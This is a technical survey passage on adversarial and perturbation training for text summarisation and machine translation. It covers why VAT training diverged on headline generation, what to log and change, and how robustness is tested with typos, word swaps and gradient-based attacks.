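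Contrastive learning turns the source text and the summary into one vector each, then raises the similarity between the vectors of matching pairs and lowers it between the others. Ordinary contrastive learning takes its wrong summaries from other pairs in the batch. These are too easy, because a pre-trained model can already separate an article about floods from a headline about football. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 for the right summary and 0.1 for a wrong one, and the similarities are divided by 0.1 before the softmax, as in CLAPS. In the usual form of the loss, the right summary has a probability of 0.9997, which leaves almost nothing to learn. Adding a wrong summary with a similarity of 0.8 lowers that probability to 0.73 and raises the loss from 0.0003 to 0.31.

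CLAPS makes such hard examples from the decoder's final hidden states H for the reference:

- An imposter is a wrong answer close to the right one. The program applies the one-step formula, moving H by ε in the direction that makes the reference least probable.
- A distant-target is a right answer that looks wrong. The program first moves H away from the source vector, then takes a second step that lowers the KL divergence from the original output, so that the words stay roughly the same.

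The model learns to push the source away from the imposter and pull it towards the distant-target. Both perturbations enter after the last decoder layer, so computing them needs only the output layer and a small pooling layer, not another pass through the network. For a single position, the gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla_{h_t} \log p(y_t) = w_{y_t} - \sum_k p_k w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the output vector of word k. The imposter therefore moves away from the correct word's vector and towards the model's average guess.

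Lee and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small, a small pre-trained encoder-decoder model, on the XSum news summaries and on Romanian-English translation.

| Training | XSum, ROUGE-1 | Translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.10 | 32.43 |
| Contrast with other pairs in the batch | 36.34 | 32.03 |
| R3F | 36.96 | 32.99 |
| CLAPS with imposters only | 37.72 | 32.55 |
| CLAPS with distant-targets only | 37.49 | 33.50 |
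| CLAPS with both | 37.89 | 33.96 |

Imposters alone improved summarisation by 1.62 points but translation by only 0.12, where distant-targets produced nearly all the gain. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The imposters may also be less subtle than intended. When the researchers turned one back into words, a headline about an ancient board game in a Chinese tomb became "America's gained vast Africa most well geographical countries, 22". The matching distant-target only changed "found" to "discovered".

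Twenty judges compared summaries from CLAPS with those from the ordinary model, and 70% preferred CLAPS. If that means 14 of the 20 judges, random choices would produce a result at least as good about one time in 17. All the tests used clean inputs, so they show better summaries but did not measure how the model handles typos.

### Random word changes on headline data

Takase and Kiyono tested their low-compute perturbations on two headline-generation tasks. For Gigaword they trained on 17.1 million pairs, most of them additional news sentences with headlines. For DUC 2004, which has 500 test sentences with four reference headlines each, they trained on 10.1 million pairs. Adversarial perturbation has no scores because its loss exploded in every run. ROUGE-L in the table measures the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order.

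| Training | Gigaword, ROUGE-1 | Gigaword, ROUGE-L | DUC 2004, ROUGE-1 | DUC 2004, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.20 | 36.21 | 32.80 | 28.26 |
| Uniform replacement | 39.81 | 36.93 | 32.56 | 28.21 |
| Similarity replacement | 39.70 | 36.77 | 32.80 | 28.28 |
| Word dropout | 39.66 | 36.59 | 33.06 | 28.51 |
| Uniform replacement and word dropout | 39.36 | 36.62 | 32.15 | 28.01 |
| Similarity replacement and word dropout | 39.56 | 36.66 | 32.80 | 28.46 |
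| Scheduled sampling | 39.20 | 36.27 | 32.83 | 28.14 |

On Gigaword, every random change except scheduled sampling raised ROUGE-1. Uniform replacement helped most, raising it by 0.61 points. This is about half of R3F's 1.16-point gain, but the models differed, and uniform replacement needs no extra computation per update. On DUC 2004, uniform replacement lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.24 points on its own and by 0.65 points when combined with word dropout.

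The DUC model wrote its headlines letter by letter, which may explain the drop. Randomly replacing 10% of the decoder's input tokens means replacing letters, and a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one wrong letter. Most of the differences are also small enough to occur by chance in a test of 500 sentences, so it is safest to conclude that random changes don't reliably help on this task. Only word dropout raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L on both test sets.

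### Summaries by large language models

Large language models now write many summaries from a plain instruction, and their output also gets worse when the input is noisy. *Controllable Abstraction in Summary Generation for Large Language Models via Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports that ROUGE-L fell from about 0.46 on clean text to about 0.32 at a noise level of 0.1. Whole documents can also be a source of noise when a summariser condenses several retrieved documents for a question-answering model. *ACoRN* (2025) found that documents with factual errors did more harm than irrelevant ones, so it includes both kinds in the training data and trains the summariser to keep to the documents that support the answer. A small shift of the embeddings would not produce this kind of noise.

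The recent method most similar to the older ones comes from *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026). Li, Wang and colleagues argue that a KL loss over the whole output can hide a serious local error, such as a changed number in an otherwise stable summary. Their method splits the output at punctuation marks, represents each segment by the average of its hidden states, matches the segments for the clean and altered input, and penalises the differences, with extra weight on the largest. They compare it with R3F and SMART, training only small added matrices in each model. The table gives the percentage change in ROUGE-L, relative to clean input, when the input has typos and deleted words, when words are replaced with synonyms, and when the article is paraphrased.

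| Model and data | Training | Typos and deletions | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | R3F | 9.5 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| | SMART | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| | Segment method | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| BART, XSum | R3F | 3.2 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| | SMART | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| | Segment method | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B, medical articles | R3F | 8.9 | 5.7 | 24.2 |
| | SMART | 8.9 | 5.9 | 22.2 |
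| | Segment method | 8.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |

SMART was much more stable than R3F with BART, so the adversarial search may matter for robustness even where random noise does as well on clean text. With Mistral-7B, the only large language model of the three, the two methods were nearly equal. The table has no row for ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether either method helped. It also gives only relative changes, which can be small even when a model's clean summaries are poor. The segment method also had an advantage because it trained on typos, synonyms and paraphrases, the same kinds of change as in the test, while R3F and SMART perturbed only the embeddings.

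Sampling makes it harder to measure the effect of altering an input, a problem that older encoder-decoder experiments mostly avoided by searching for the most probable output. Bhatnagar and colleagues had three small language models, with three to four billion parameters, summarise the same unaltered document 100 times with the same instruction. For one news article, a Llama model's summaries ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the reference. Factual agreement with the source varied even more. For another article, Gemma 3's best and worst summaries were 0.99 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If such a model gives a worse summary of an altered input, the cause may be sampling rather than the alteration.

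## Recognising and handling training that diverges

When Takase and Kiyono trained headline generators with adversarial perturbations, every run diverged, meaning the loss exploded and did not recover. They did not investigate the cause, but their other experiments rule out the simplest explanations. Adversarial training can also fail without the loss exploding, which is easier to miss.

### The failed runs

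Takase and Kiyono trained two models with virtual adversarial training (VAT), and neither converged. The model for the Gigaword test set had eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers, and it failed to converge with any of the several random seeds they tried. Its 17.1 million training pairs consisted of the usual 3.8 million Gigaword pairs and first sentences of web news articles paired with their headlines. The model for DUC 2004 had the standard big Transformer design.

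Both models used the hyperparameters from the translation experiments. Takase and Kiyono judged that searching for better ones would take too much computation, so they reported no adversarial scores for summarisation. They don't report the update at which the loss exploded, or whether the clean or the perturbed part of the loss rose first. Either detail would have helped to find the cause.

Sato and colleagues reported in 2019 that VAT needed no heavy hyperparameter search beyond the one for the underlying model, and they expected it to improve translation on other datasets too. But they tested it only on translation, training on about 200,000 pairs, plus back-translated text in some runs. Takase and Kiyono are unlikely to have misunderstood the method, because Shun Kiyono worked on both studies and Sato shared his code for the later one. More probably, ε = 1 and λ = 1 suit a fair range of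 translation tasks but not headline generation.

A search for a stable ε might have cost less than they feared. They estimated 1,800 dollars for a big English-German run of 50,000 updates, so running five values of ε to the end would cost 9,000 dollars. If the loss explodes early at unstable settings, though, each run can stop after 5,000 updates, and all five would cost about 900 dollars.

### What the successful runs rule out

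The table lists all of Takase and Kiyono's adversarial experiments, with scores for ordinary and adversarial training.

| Task | Model | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | Small | 160,000 | BLEU 35.22 → 36.09 |
| English to German | Base | 4.5 million | BLEU 26.59 → 26.72 |
| English to German | Big | 4.5 million | BLEU 26.88 → 27.34 |
| English to German | Eight layers | 4.5 million real, 20 million synthetic | BLEU 29.02 → 29.43 |
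| Grammar correction | Big, already trained | Fine-tuning data | F-score 64.74 → 65.90 |
| Gigaword headlines | Eight layers | 17.1 million | Loss exploded |
| DUC 2004 headlines | Big | 10.1 million | Loss exploded |

Model size can't fully explain the failures, because both designs that failed on headlines trained successfully on translation. The amount of data can't either, because the eight-layer model trained successfully on a translation set with more pairs than the headline set. The headline data alone didn't cause the failures, since ordinary training and all the random input changes worked on the same pairs.

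The Gigaword and DUC models both failed, so output length doesn't fit as a cause. The Gigaword model generated short headlines in sub-word tokens, so its outputs were probably shorter than a translation. The DUC model generated single letters, so its outputs had more tokens than most translations.

The two failed experiments share a few features. A headline leaves out much of the source sentence, and some of the training pairs came from crawled news, where the first sentence may not contain what the headline reports. Both models were also trained with perturbations from the first update, whereas Takase and Kiyono first trained the grammar model without them. But the translation models also started from scratch, so that alone cannot explain the failures. The same applies to each explanation below that concerns the method itself, because the method worked elsewhere.

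### Possible causes

None of the following explanations has been tested on the failed runs.

**The perturbation may have been too long for the embeddings.** Zuo and colleagues trained a big Transformer on 4.5 million English-German pairs and limited the perturbation to 0.3 for the whole sentence, less than a third of Takase and Kiyono's ε. If ε = 1 was close to the largest workable value, a small difference in the data could have made training diverge. For this to be the cause, the embeddings would have had to develop differently on headlines than in translation, for example by staying shorter. *DeBERTa* (2020), a paper on a pre-trained language model, gives some support to the idea that scale matters. It reports that the lengths of embedding vectors vary more in models with billions of parameters, which makes adversarial training somewhat unstable. But the eight-layer model had only about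 400 million parameters, judging by its layer sizes.

**Per-token scaling** is the candidate that best fits summarisation. If the code followed Takase and Kiyono's printed formula, every source token moved by the full length ε, however small its gradient. Suppose a sentence has 30 tokens and its headline depends on 8 of them. The gradients at the other 22 are close to zero and their directions may be little more than noise, but those tokens still move by ε. With one limit for the whole sentence, they would hardly move. A translation depends on almost every source word, so the problem would arise less often in translation.

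*ZeroGrad* (2021) offers a loose parallel from work on images. It attributes sudden failures in one-step adversarial training to tiny, fragile gradient entries, which the sign-based formula turns into full-size steps. But the explanation is incomplete, because moving a word that doesn't matter to the headline should do little harm. For it to hold, the shifts would have to be long enough to make the model treat unimportant words as important.

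**Half-precision limits.** Many training programs store numbers in 16 bits to save time and memory. The largest number in this format is 65,504, and gradient entries below about 0.00017 have squares that round to zero. If all of a token's entries are that small, its norm is zero, and dividing by it gives an invalid result unless the program adds a constant large enough to survive rounding. Near-zero gradients are probably common in headline generation, so this could compound the problem with per-token scaling. Takase and Kiyono don't mention which precision they used, and "exploded" suggests that they saw the loss grow, whereas an invalid number usually appears abruptly.

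**A gradient through the clean output.** VAT's loss is KL(p‖q), where p is the clean output and q the perturbed one. Its gradients with respect to the scores that produce the two distributions are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z^{q}_k} = q_k - p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z^{p}_k} = p_k\left(\log\frac{p_k}{q_k} - \mathrm{KL}\right).$$

The gradient through the perturbed output q always lies between −1 and 1 for each word. The gradient through the clean output p has no upper limit, because it contains a logarithm that grows as $q_k$ approaches zero. If the clean output gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the perturbed output gives the second word one in a million, the gradient for each word is 0.5 in size through q and 3.5 through p. Treating p as a constant removes the gradient through p. *A unified cross-attention model for predicting antigen binding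 specificity* (2024), which applies VAT to immune-system proteins, writes the clean prediction with separate parameters, the usual notation for holding it constant. Takase and Kiyono's formula uses the same parameters for both predictions, but so does the formula in the translation experiments that worked.

Adam, the usual optimiser for Transformers, averages recent gradients and divides the result by their typical size. This protects training against a loss that is always large, but less well against one extreme batch. With the averaging constants that Zuo and colleagues used (0.9 and 0.98), a gradient far larger than all the recent ones immediately moves each parameter by about 0.7 times the learning rate. Because the gradient stays in the average, it keeps pushing the parameter in the same direction over later steps, for a total movement of nearly 8 times the learning rate. A sentence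 with an unusually harmful perturbation could cause this, most easily when the learning rate is at its peak after warm-up, the initial phase in which it gradually rises.

In the one known case where researchers identified the cause of training divergence, Wang and colleagues' language model diverged only when gradients flowed through the length of the perturbation. SALT differentiates through the perturbation and trained well, so doing this does not always cause divergence.

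### When the limit applies to each entry

Limiting each entry of the perturbation (the ℓ∞ norm) makes training more sensitive to ε than limiting its total length (the ℓ2 norm). In the German-English experiments of Zuo and colleagues, SMART's results became unstable under the per-entry limit, meaning that translation quality varied with ε, not that the loss exploded. SALT also tolerated a narrower range of ε under that limit, so the researchers limited the total length instead.

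Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, measured the difference on a much wider scale. They fine-tuned BERT to sort customers' banking questions into 77 categories, using 1,000 training examples and updating only small added matrices. Ordinary training reached 66.4% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy with one-step perturbations, in per cent.

| ε | Limit on each entry | Limit on total length |
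|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 70.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.4 | 68.3 |
| 0.001 | 63.0 | 67.8 |
| 0.0001 | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| 0.00001 | 67.4 | 67.4 |

Random guessing would score about 1.3%, so the model learned almost nothing with a per-entry limit of 0.01 or more. The best setting also used a per-entry limit, but a limit ten times as large did worse than ordinary training. With a limit on the perturbation's total length, the gain was the same at 0.1 and 1.

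The size of the perturbation is part of the explanation. A 20-token question has 15,360 embedding entries in BERT, so shifting each by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.24. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a norm of 1 worked well in the other column. However, the printed procedure for that column seems to compute one norm over a whole batch, in which case each question received only a fraction of the shift. The sign-based step also moves every entry equally, including those that hardly affect the loss, much as per-token scaling moves every word equally.

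Cohen and colleagues trained on the perturbed loss alone after three ordinary epochs. Translation models usually keep the clean loss as well, so they should collapse less easily. At 0.001, just below the value where training collapsed, accuracy varied by 5.7 points between runs, compared with 1.2 at 0.0001. A setting that works with one seed and fails with another is probably too close to collapse.

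### Failures without an explosion

If the clean training loss stops falling at a higher level than in an ordinary run, the model is underfitting. Zuo and colleagues attributed this to overly strong perturbations when SMART's loss stayed above SALT's on a sentiment test and a sentence-similarity test. Spotting the problem requires a comparison run on the same data, because a loss that flattens at 2.1, for example, looks normal unless you know that ordinary training reaches 1.9.

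Another sign is a perturbed loss that soon equals the clean loss. The model may have become robust, but the embeddings may instead have grown so large that the perturbation has little effect. Miyato and colleagues solved this problem by normalising the embeddings. Yasunaga and colleagues normalise them in the baseline as well as the adversarial model, to keep the comparison fair.

One-step adversarial training of image classifiers can also fail because the attack stops finding harmful perturbations. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) found that, on handwritten digits, the perturbations raised the loss by a growing amount at first, but this effect then fell rapidly. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the same failure. Around epoch 13, accuracy against the one-step attack suddenly rose while accuracy against a ten-step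 attack dropped, because the network had learned to resist only the weaker attack.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that this failure is more likely with larger steps and less likely for images with small gradients. The finding about gradients is slightly at odds with the account in *ZeroGrad*, although an image can have a large gradient overall and still contain many tiny entries. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) avoided the failure by adding stronger random noise before the step and not clipping the result to the limit.

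Text models may be less prone to this problem. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared one-step and multi-step perturbations on 1,000 film reviews and found that they pointed in similar directions. If this also holds for encoder-decoder models, extra ascent steps would add computation without fixing much. A quick check is to compute a three-step perturbation for one fixed validation batch every few thousand updates. If it raises the loss far more than the one-step perturbation does, the model has learned to resist only the one-step perturbation.

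A run can also finish normally without improving the model. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 200 question-answering examples. On one dataset, 58.9% of answers matched the reference exactly with ordinary training, 57.0% with FreeLB and 52.6% with SMART. On the other, the score rose from 68.1 to 76.6 with FreeLB but fell to 66.7 with SMART. *SecPO* (2026) reports a similar result from training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore malicious instructions hidden in its input. Six versions trained with perturbed embeddings let through 2.2% to 7.0% of attacks, while training on fixed attack texts let through 1.8%. Neither paper describes an exploding loss, and in both the problem was visible only in the comparison with a simpler method.

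### What to log

A program should record the clean and perturbed losses separately, because their sum doesn't show which one rose first. It should also record the norm of the parameter gradient, the average norms of the embeddings and perturbations, and the number of updates skipped because of overflow. Frequent checkpoints make it possible to rerun the last updates before a failure.

If the perturbed loss rises well before the clean loss, the perturbation is probably too strong. If both jump at the same update after a very large gradient, the learning rate or a single bad batch is a more likely cause. Invalid numbers without any earlier rise in loss suggest a problem with numerical precision. These diagnoses are inferred from how the method works, and no published experiment has tested them on a diverging translation or summarisation model.

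A perturbed loss below the clean loss is another useful signal, because it means the step has gone past the region where the gradient predicts the loss well. Suppose the loss along the gradient direction is 1 + 0.5t − t², where t is the distance moved. A step of 1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.5, whereas a step of 0.1 raises it to 1.04. When the perturbed loss is lower, Cohen and colleagues' program divides ε by ten until it exceeds the clean loss. They don't test how much this rule contributes, and it would not catch a perturbation that raises the loss far too much.

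### What to change first

Before changing the method, it is worth confirming that an ordinary run with the same data and seed stays stable. If it does, the changes below can be tried in order, starting with the test that needs the least compute and the change with the most evidence behind it. Each change needs its own short run, because testing several together would leave the cause unknown.

| Change | Evidence that it helps |
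|---|---|
| Repeat the failing updates in full precision | Practice only |
| Divide ε by ten | Experiments on classifiers by Cohen and colleagues; translation models of Zuo and colleagues trained successfully with ε of 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Use one norm for the whole sentence | Indirect: Sato and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues limit the whole sentence, but neither compares the two scalings |
| Hold the perturbation constant in the update | Wang and colleagues' experiment on a language model |
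| Hold the clean output constant in the update | Practice only |
| Clip large gradients, lower the learning rate or lengthen warm-up | Practice only; Zuo and colleagues clip gradients when fine-tuning BERT |
| Train normally first, then add the perturbation | Takase and Kiyono's grammar correction worked this way, without a comparison from scratch |
| Normalise the embeddings before perturbing them | *DeBERTa* reports a substantial improvement but gives no scores without it |

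Most programs already hold the perturbation constant by default. *VirAAL* (2020), which applies VAT to language understanding, states that no gradient passes through the perturbation. This issue matters mainly to people who write their own code, where omitting an instruction can let the gradient through unnoticed.

Starting from a trained model also has risks. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) finds that adversarial fine-tuning takes several times as many iterations as ordinary fine-tuning, and that the model gradually forgets what it learned in pre-training and overfits the new data. These findings are for training against strong attacks, so a small ε may do less damage. Cohen and colleagues ran three ordinary epochs before the adversarial ones, but don't report results without the ordinary ones.

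Normalisation comes last because it changes the model and requires a new choice of ε. The 2020 *DeBERTa* experiments used it only for the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Fu and Wang recently proposed another way to control the embeddings of large language models, which is to penalise the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions, and Fu and Wang's theory suggests that they should be neither too large nor too small. They aim for robustness to attacks and don't present the penalty as a cure for training divergence.

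If the loss still explodes with ε = 0.1, whole-sentence scaling and the clean output held constant, it makes sense to stop and use a perturbation that needs less compute, such as word dropout. Further runs would offer only a small gain. Word dropout gained more than adversarial perturbation on the largest translation dataset, and raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L on both headline test sets.

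## Testing whether the trained model is more robust

To test robustness, researchers damage the source side of a test set, leave the reference translations unchanged, and compare the model's scores on the clean and damaged versions. The share of the clean score that remains measures robustness better than the score on damaged text, which favours any model with better clean quality. But the share alone favours a poor model whose score has little room to fall, so a test should report both.

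### Random word swaps

The crudest test replaces words at random. Takase and Kiyono did this to the source sentences of their seven English-German news test sets, drawing each new word uniformly from the vocabulary. The table gives the average BLEU of their big Transformer with 1%, 5% or 10% of the words replaced, and the share of its BLEU on clean input that it kept with 10% replaced.

| Training | Clean | 1% | 5% | 10% | Share kept |
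|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.88 | 25.81 | 21.94 | 17.80 | 66% |
| VAT | 27.34 | 26.32 | 22.43 | 18.08 | 66% |
| Scheduled sampling | 26.99 | 25.89 | 22.08 | 17.93 | 66% |
| Word dropout | 27.52 | 26.48 | 22.84 | 18.56 | 67% |
| Uniform replacement | 27.57 | 26.58 | 23.14 | 18.93 | 69% |
| Similarity replacement | 27.37 | 26.95 | 25.34 | 23.13 | 85% |
| Similarity replacement and word dropout | 27.57 | 27.15 | 25.60 | 23.58 | 86% |

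Takase and Kiyono conclude that every method made the model more robust, because every method beats ordinary training on damaged text. But VAT was already 0.46 points ahead of ordinary training on clean text. With 10% of the words replaced, its lead was 0.28 points, and both models kept the same share of their clean-text scores.

Suppose a model mistranslates the tenth of its output that corresponds to the replaced words and translates the rest as well as before. A run of n words then survives with probability $0.9^n$. BLEU takes the geometric mean over runs of one to four words, so it falls to roughly $0.9^{2.5} = 0.77$ of its clean value. The ordinary model kept only 66%, which suggests that each random word also spoiled the translation of words around it.

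Similarity replacement kept more than 77%, so that model must have predicted some of the missing words from context, though it's hard to see how it learned to. Uniform replacement, which trains on exactly the kind of noise in the test, kept only 69%. Depending on the length of the embeddings, similarity sampling can draw almost uniformly, which should match uniform replacement, or mostly return the original word, which should match ordinary training. At intermediate lengths it draws true neighbours, but training on near-synonyms seems unlikely to teach a model to ignore unrelated words. The paper doesn't discuss the gap, and the experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on the 85%.

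The test can also penalise faithful translation. If "supported" becomes "giraffe" in "the minister supported the plan", the reference still contains "supported". A model that translates "giraffe" faithfully loses points, while one that ignores the source and writes the most likely verb may gain them. A high share kept can therefore reflect good guessing, which users don't always want.

### Similar-word swaps

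Swapping words for similar ones preserves more of the meaning. Cheng and colleagues tested robustness this way when they introduced AdvGen, replacing 5%, 10% or 15% of the words in each Chinese sentence with words that had similar embeddings. They made 100 altered versions of each sentence and kept the one that a bidirectional language model scored highest. All the models in the table are base Transformers, and the embedding perturbation is the gold-label kind, applied to the source side.

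| Training | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | Share kept at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 | 41.54 | 38.84 | 35.71 | 80% |
| Embedding perturbation | 45.11 | 42.11 | 39.39 | 36.44 | 81% |
| Stability training with replaced words | 45.78 | 42.90 | 40.58 | 38.46 | 84% |
| AdvGen | 46.95 | 44.20 | 41.71 | 39.89 | 85% |

By the rule of thumb above, losing 15% of the words completely would leave 67% of the BLEU score. Even the ordinary model kept 80% with 15% of the words replaced, presumably because many of the new words meant nearly the same as the old ones. With 5% replaced, all four models kept 93% or 94%, so they differ in robustness only when many words are replaced.

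Cheng and colleagues also measured stability by computing the BLEU of each model's translation of the damaged sentence, with its translation of the clean sentence as the reference. At 15%, the scores were 52.50 for ordinary training, 53.51 for embedding perturbation, 56.11 for stability training and 60.70 for AdvGen. This measure doesn't assess the quality of the clean translations. It also penalises every change in the output, including changes that a different source word should cause, so a model that gave the same output for every input would score 100.

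Two features of the experiment favour AdvGen. The sentences came from the validation set that Cheng and colleagues had used to tune AdvGen's settings. The damaged sentences also resembled AdvGen's training inputs, since in both cases a bidirectional language model favoured words that fit the context. Replacing a word with an embedding neighbour can change the meaning, as when "he" becomes "she", and the reference is then wrong for every model.

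The two experiments differ in language pair, model size, type of damage and adversarial loss, but embedding perturbation had similar effects in both. It raised BLEU by 0.3 to 0.7 points at every level of damage and changed the share of BLEU kept by less than one percentage point. Translation therefore improved on both clean and damaged text, but robustness hardly did. Training on swapped words did help against swapped words, although uniform replacement helped very little. Neither paper reports how much these scores vary between runs, so a gap of one or two percentage points in the share kept is weak evidence of a difference.

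### How far a word is from its neighbours

Geometry offers an explanation. A shifted embedding can stand in for another word only if that word's embedding lies within reach of the shift. If two embeddings both have length ℓ and the cosine between them is c, the distance between them is $\ell\sqrt{2 - 2c}$. A token that moves a distance ρ can therefore reach the other word only if

$$c \ge 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{2\ell^2}.$$

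The table applies this to ε = 1, a sentence of 25 tokens and embeddings of 512 numbers, with the vector lengths that common programs use at the start of training. The values for whole-sentence scaling are based on the assumption that all tokens have equally long gradients.

| Where and how the shift applies | Distance a token moves | Distance to an unrelated word | Cosine needed to reach a neighbour |
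|---|---|---|---|
| Before the multiplication, per token | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| Before the multiplication, whole sentence | 0.2 | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| After the multiplication, per token | 1 | 32 | 0.999 |
| After the multiplication, whole sentence | 0.2 | 32 | 0.99996 |

In the last three rows, the ball around a word probably contains no other word, because even close synonyms rarely have almost parallel embeddings. Only in the first row could it contain others. Training changes the distances between words, and neither paper reports them for the trained models. Anyone with a trained model can check by comparing the distance from each word to its nearest neighbour in the embedding matrix with the length of the shift.

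Even a perturbation ball that contains other words doesn't guarantee useful training, because the gradient seldom points towards any of them. Suppose a neighbouring word lies at distance 1 from a token, and the shift, also of length 1, has a cosine of 0.07 with the direction towards that word. The shifted token is then $\sqrt{1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.07} = 1.36$ from the neighbour, further than before, and the model learns to handle a point where there is no word.

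Attackers have to deal with the same gaps. The attack in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) shifts the embeddings along a gradient, then replaces each one with the nearest real token. If this produces a sentence the attack has already tried, it keeps the shifted vectors and moves them further.

Embedding perturbations cannot reproduce typos for another reason. A misspelled word usually splits into more tokens than the correct one. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) put a neighbouring-key typo into every word of an English test set, which raised the average for an English-French model's tokenizer from 1.25 tokens per word to 2.71. An embedding perturbation changes the vectors of the original tokens but adds no new tokens, so however large it is, it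 cannot turn the clean sequence into the longer misspelled one.

### Attacks that use the model's gradient

An attack computed from the gradient of the model under test measures something close to the worst case. It has to be recomputed for each model, because altered sentences that fool one model may not fool another. This problem may also have affected the SummAttacker comparison. The bigger problem is that the attack may succeed by changing what the sentence means. Michel and colleagues give the example of changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". A model that translates the altered sentence correctly then scores lower against the original reference.

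Their criterion, s + d > 1, separates the two cases by requiring more damage to the translation than to the source. In one French sentence, the attack misspelled three words and left a source similarity s of 0.81. The translation shrank to "de plus.", a relative drop d of 0.84. This is more than the 0.19 lost in the source, so the failure came from the model.

To choose a similarity measure, they had people rate 900 pairs of French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English ones from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (same meaning, in well-formed text). The ratings correlated more strongly with chrF, which compares runs of characters, than with BLEU (0.586 against 0.415 in French, and 0.497 against 0.357 in English). Of the French pairs rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF above 78 out of 100. Attacks on French that could use any replacement word averaged 73 to 74, below that level, and letter swaps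 averaged 87 to 88.

A correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 still leaves many mistakes. For example, "possible" and "impossible" share most of their letters but have opposite meanings. The measure also fails on the output side in one of the paper's examples, where the clean translation was "This was in July 1969" and the attacked one was "This is. in 1969." The month had disappeared, but d was zero, probably because the reference began with "This is". Having people read the pairs is safer for a small test set.

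The same paper tests whether training against one kind of attack protects against another. An attack that swapped letters in three words reduced the chrF of a recurrent French-English model by 23.6% after ordinary training. The reduction was 15.7% after training only on sentences altered by letter swaps. After training on unrestricted word replacements, also chosen with the gradient, it was 25.7%, slightly worse than after ordinary training. The pattern was the same for German and Czech.

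Attack success rates need similar care. Sadrizadeh and colleagues tried to force chosen words into translations of 1,000 English news sentences. They got the French word for "war" into 99.3% of the translations and the German word into 83.8%. The altered sentences had an average similarity to the originals of 0.83 for French and 0.77 for German. Success means only that the word appears, so these high rates don't measure how often the translation was wrong. In their published example, the attack changed "additional bureaucracy" to "additional workforce", and the translation of "rescue package" changed from *plan de sauvetage* to *programme de sauvetage*. Both French phrases are correct, so the attack succeeded without producing an error.

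Later work replaced hand-designed rules with learned ones. According to *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), some researchers used the similarity measures as rewards for a program that learns to generate attacks. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trains a language model to rewrite source sentences to make them harder to translate. The old reference translation may no longer fit a rewritten sentence, so such a test depends heavily on how well an automatic measure can judge a translation without a reference.

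### Typos

Collections of real misspellings, such as the one Belinkov and Bisk used, are close to what users type but cover a limited set of words, whereas typos can be simulated for any word. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the simulation more realistic with a program called MulTypo. It picks long words more often than short ones and tends to place the error towards the middle or end of a word. It then replaces a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard for the text's language, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed by different hands. On average, people judged 10.0 out of 15 English sentences with these typos natural, compared with 4.8 for typos generated without regard to keyboard layout.

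The choice of typos can change the result considerably when many words are affected. Zhao and colleagues tested a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters on translating sentences with three kinds of errors. With typos in 10% of the words, it scored 35.35 for MulTypo, 35.20 for edits taken from Wikipedia and 35.47 for random letter changes. At 70%, the scores were 29.68, 22.47 and 24.21. The Wikipedia collection also contains edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, so typos don't account for all of its larger drop in score.

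This makes it risky to compare robustness figures from different papers. *perturber* (2026) attributes the problem to researchers writing their own code for each alteration, and offers a shared set of 68 alterations in 11 families. It also measures whether each alteration preserves the meaning, which uncovered two defects in its own code.

As with SummAttacker, a convincing typo test uses a kind of error that the training left out.

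### Social-media text

Posts by real users are the most realistic test but also the hardest to interpret. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019) describes a competition on MTNT, a set of Reddit comments with professional translations. The comments contain misspellings ("recieve"), slang ("wanna"), mixed languages ("This is so kawaii") and profanity. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019) explains that the collectors kept only the "noisiest" comments, which contained unknown words or to which a language model gave a low probability. It also lists celebrity names and Reddit terms such as "upvote" among the difficulties.

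A model can therefore score low on MTNT because it has never seen words like "upvote", even if it is not fragile. Spelling plays a small part, as only about 2.18% of the English words in one part of the set are misspelled. Further training on similar comments may raise the score by teaching the model the vocabulary, but this gain would not show that the model is more robust to typos.

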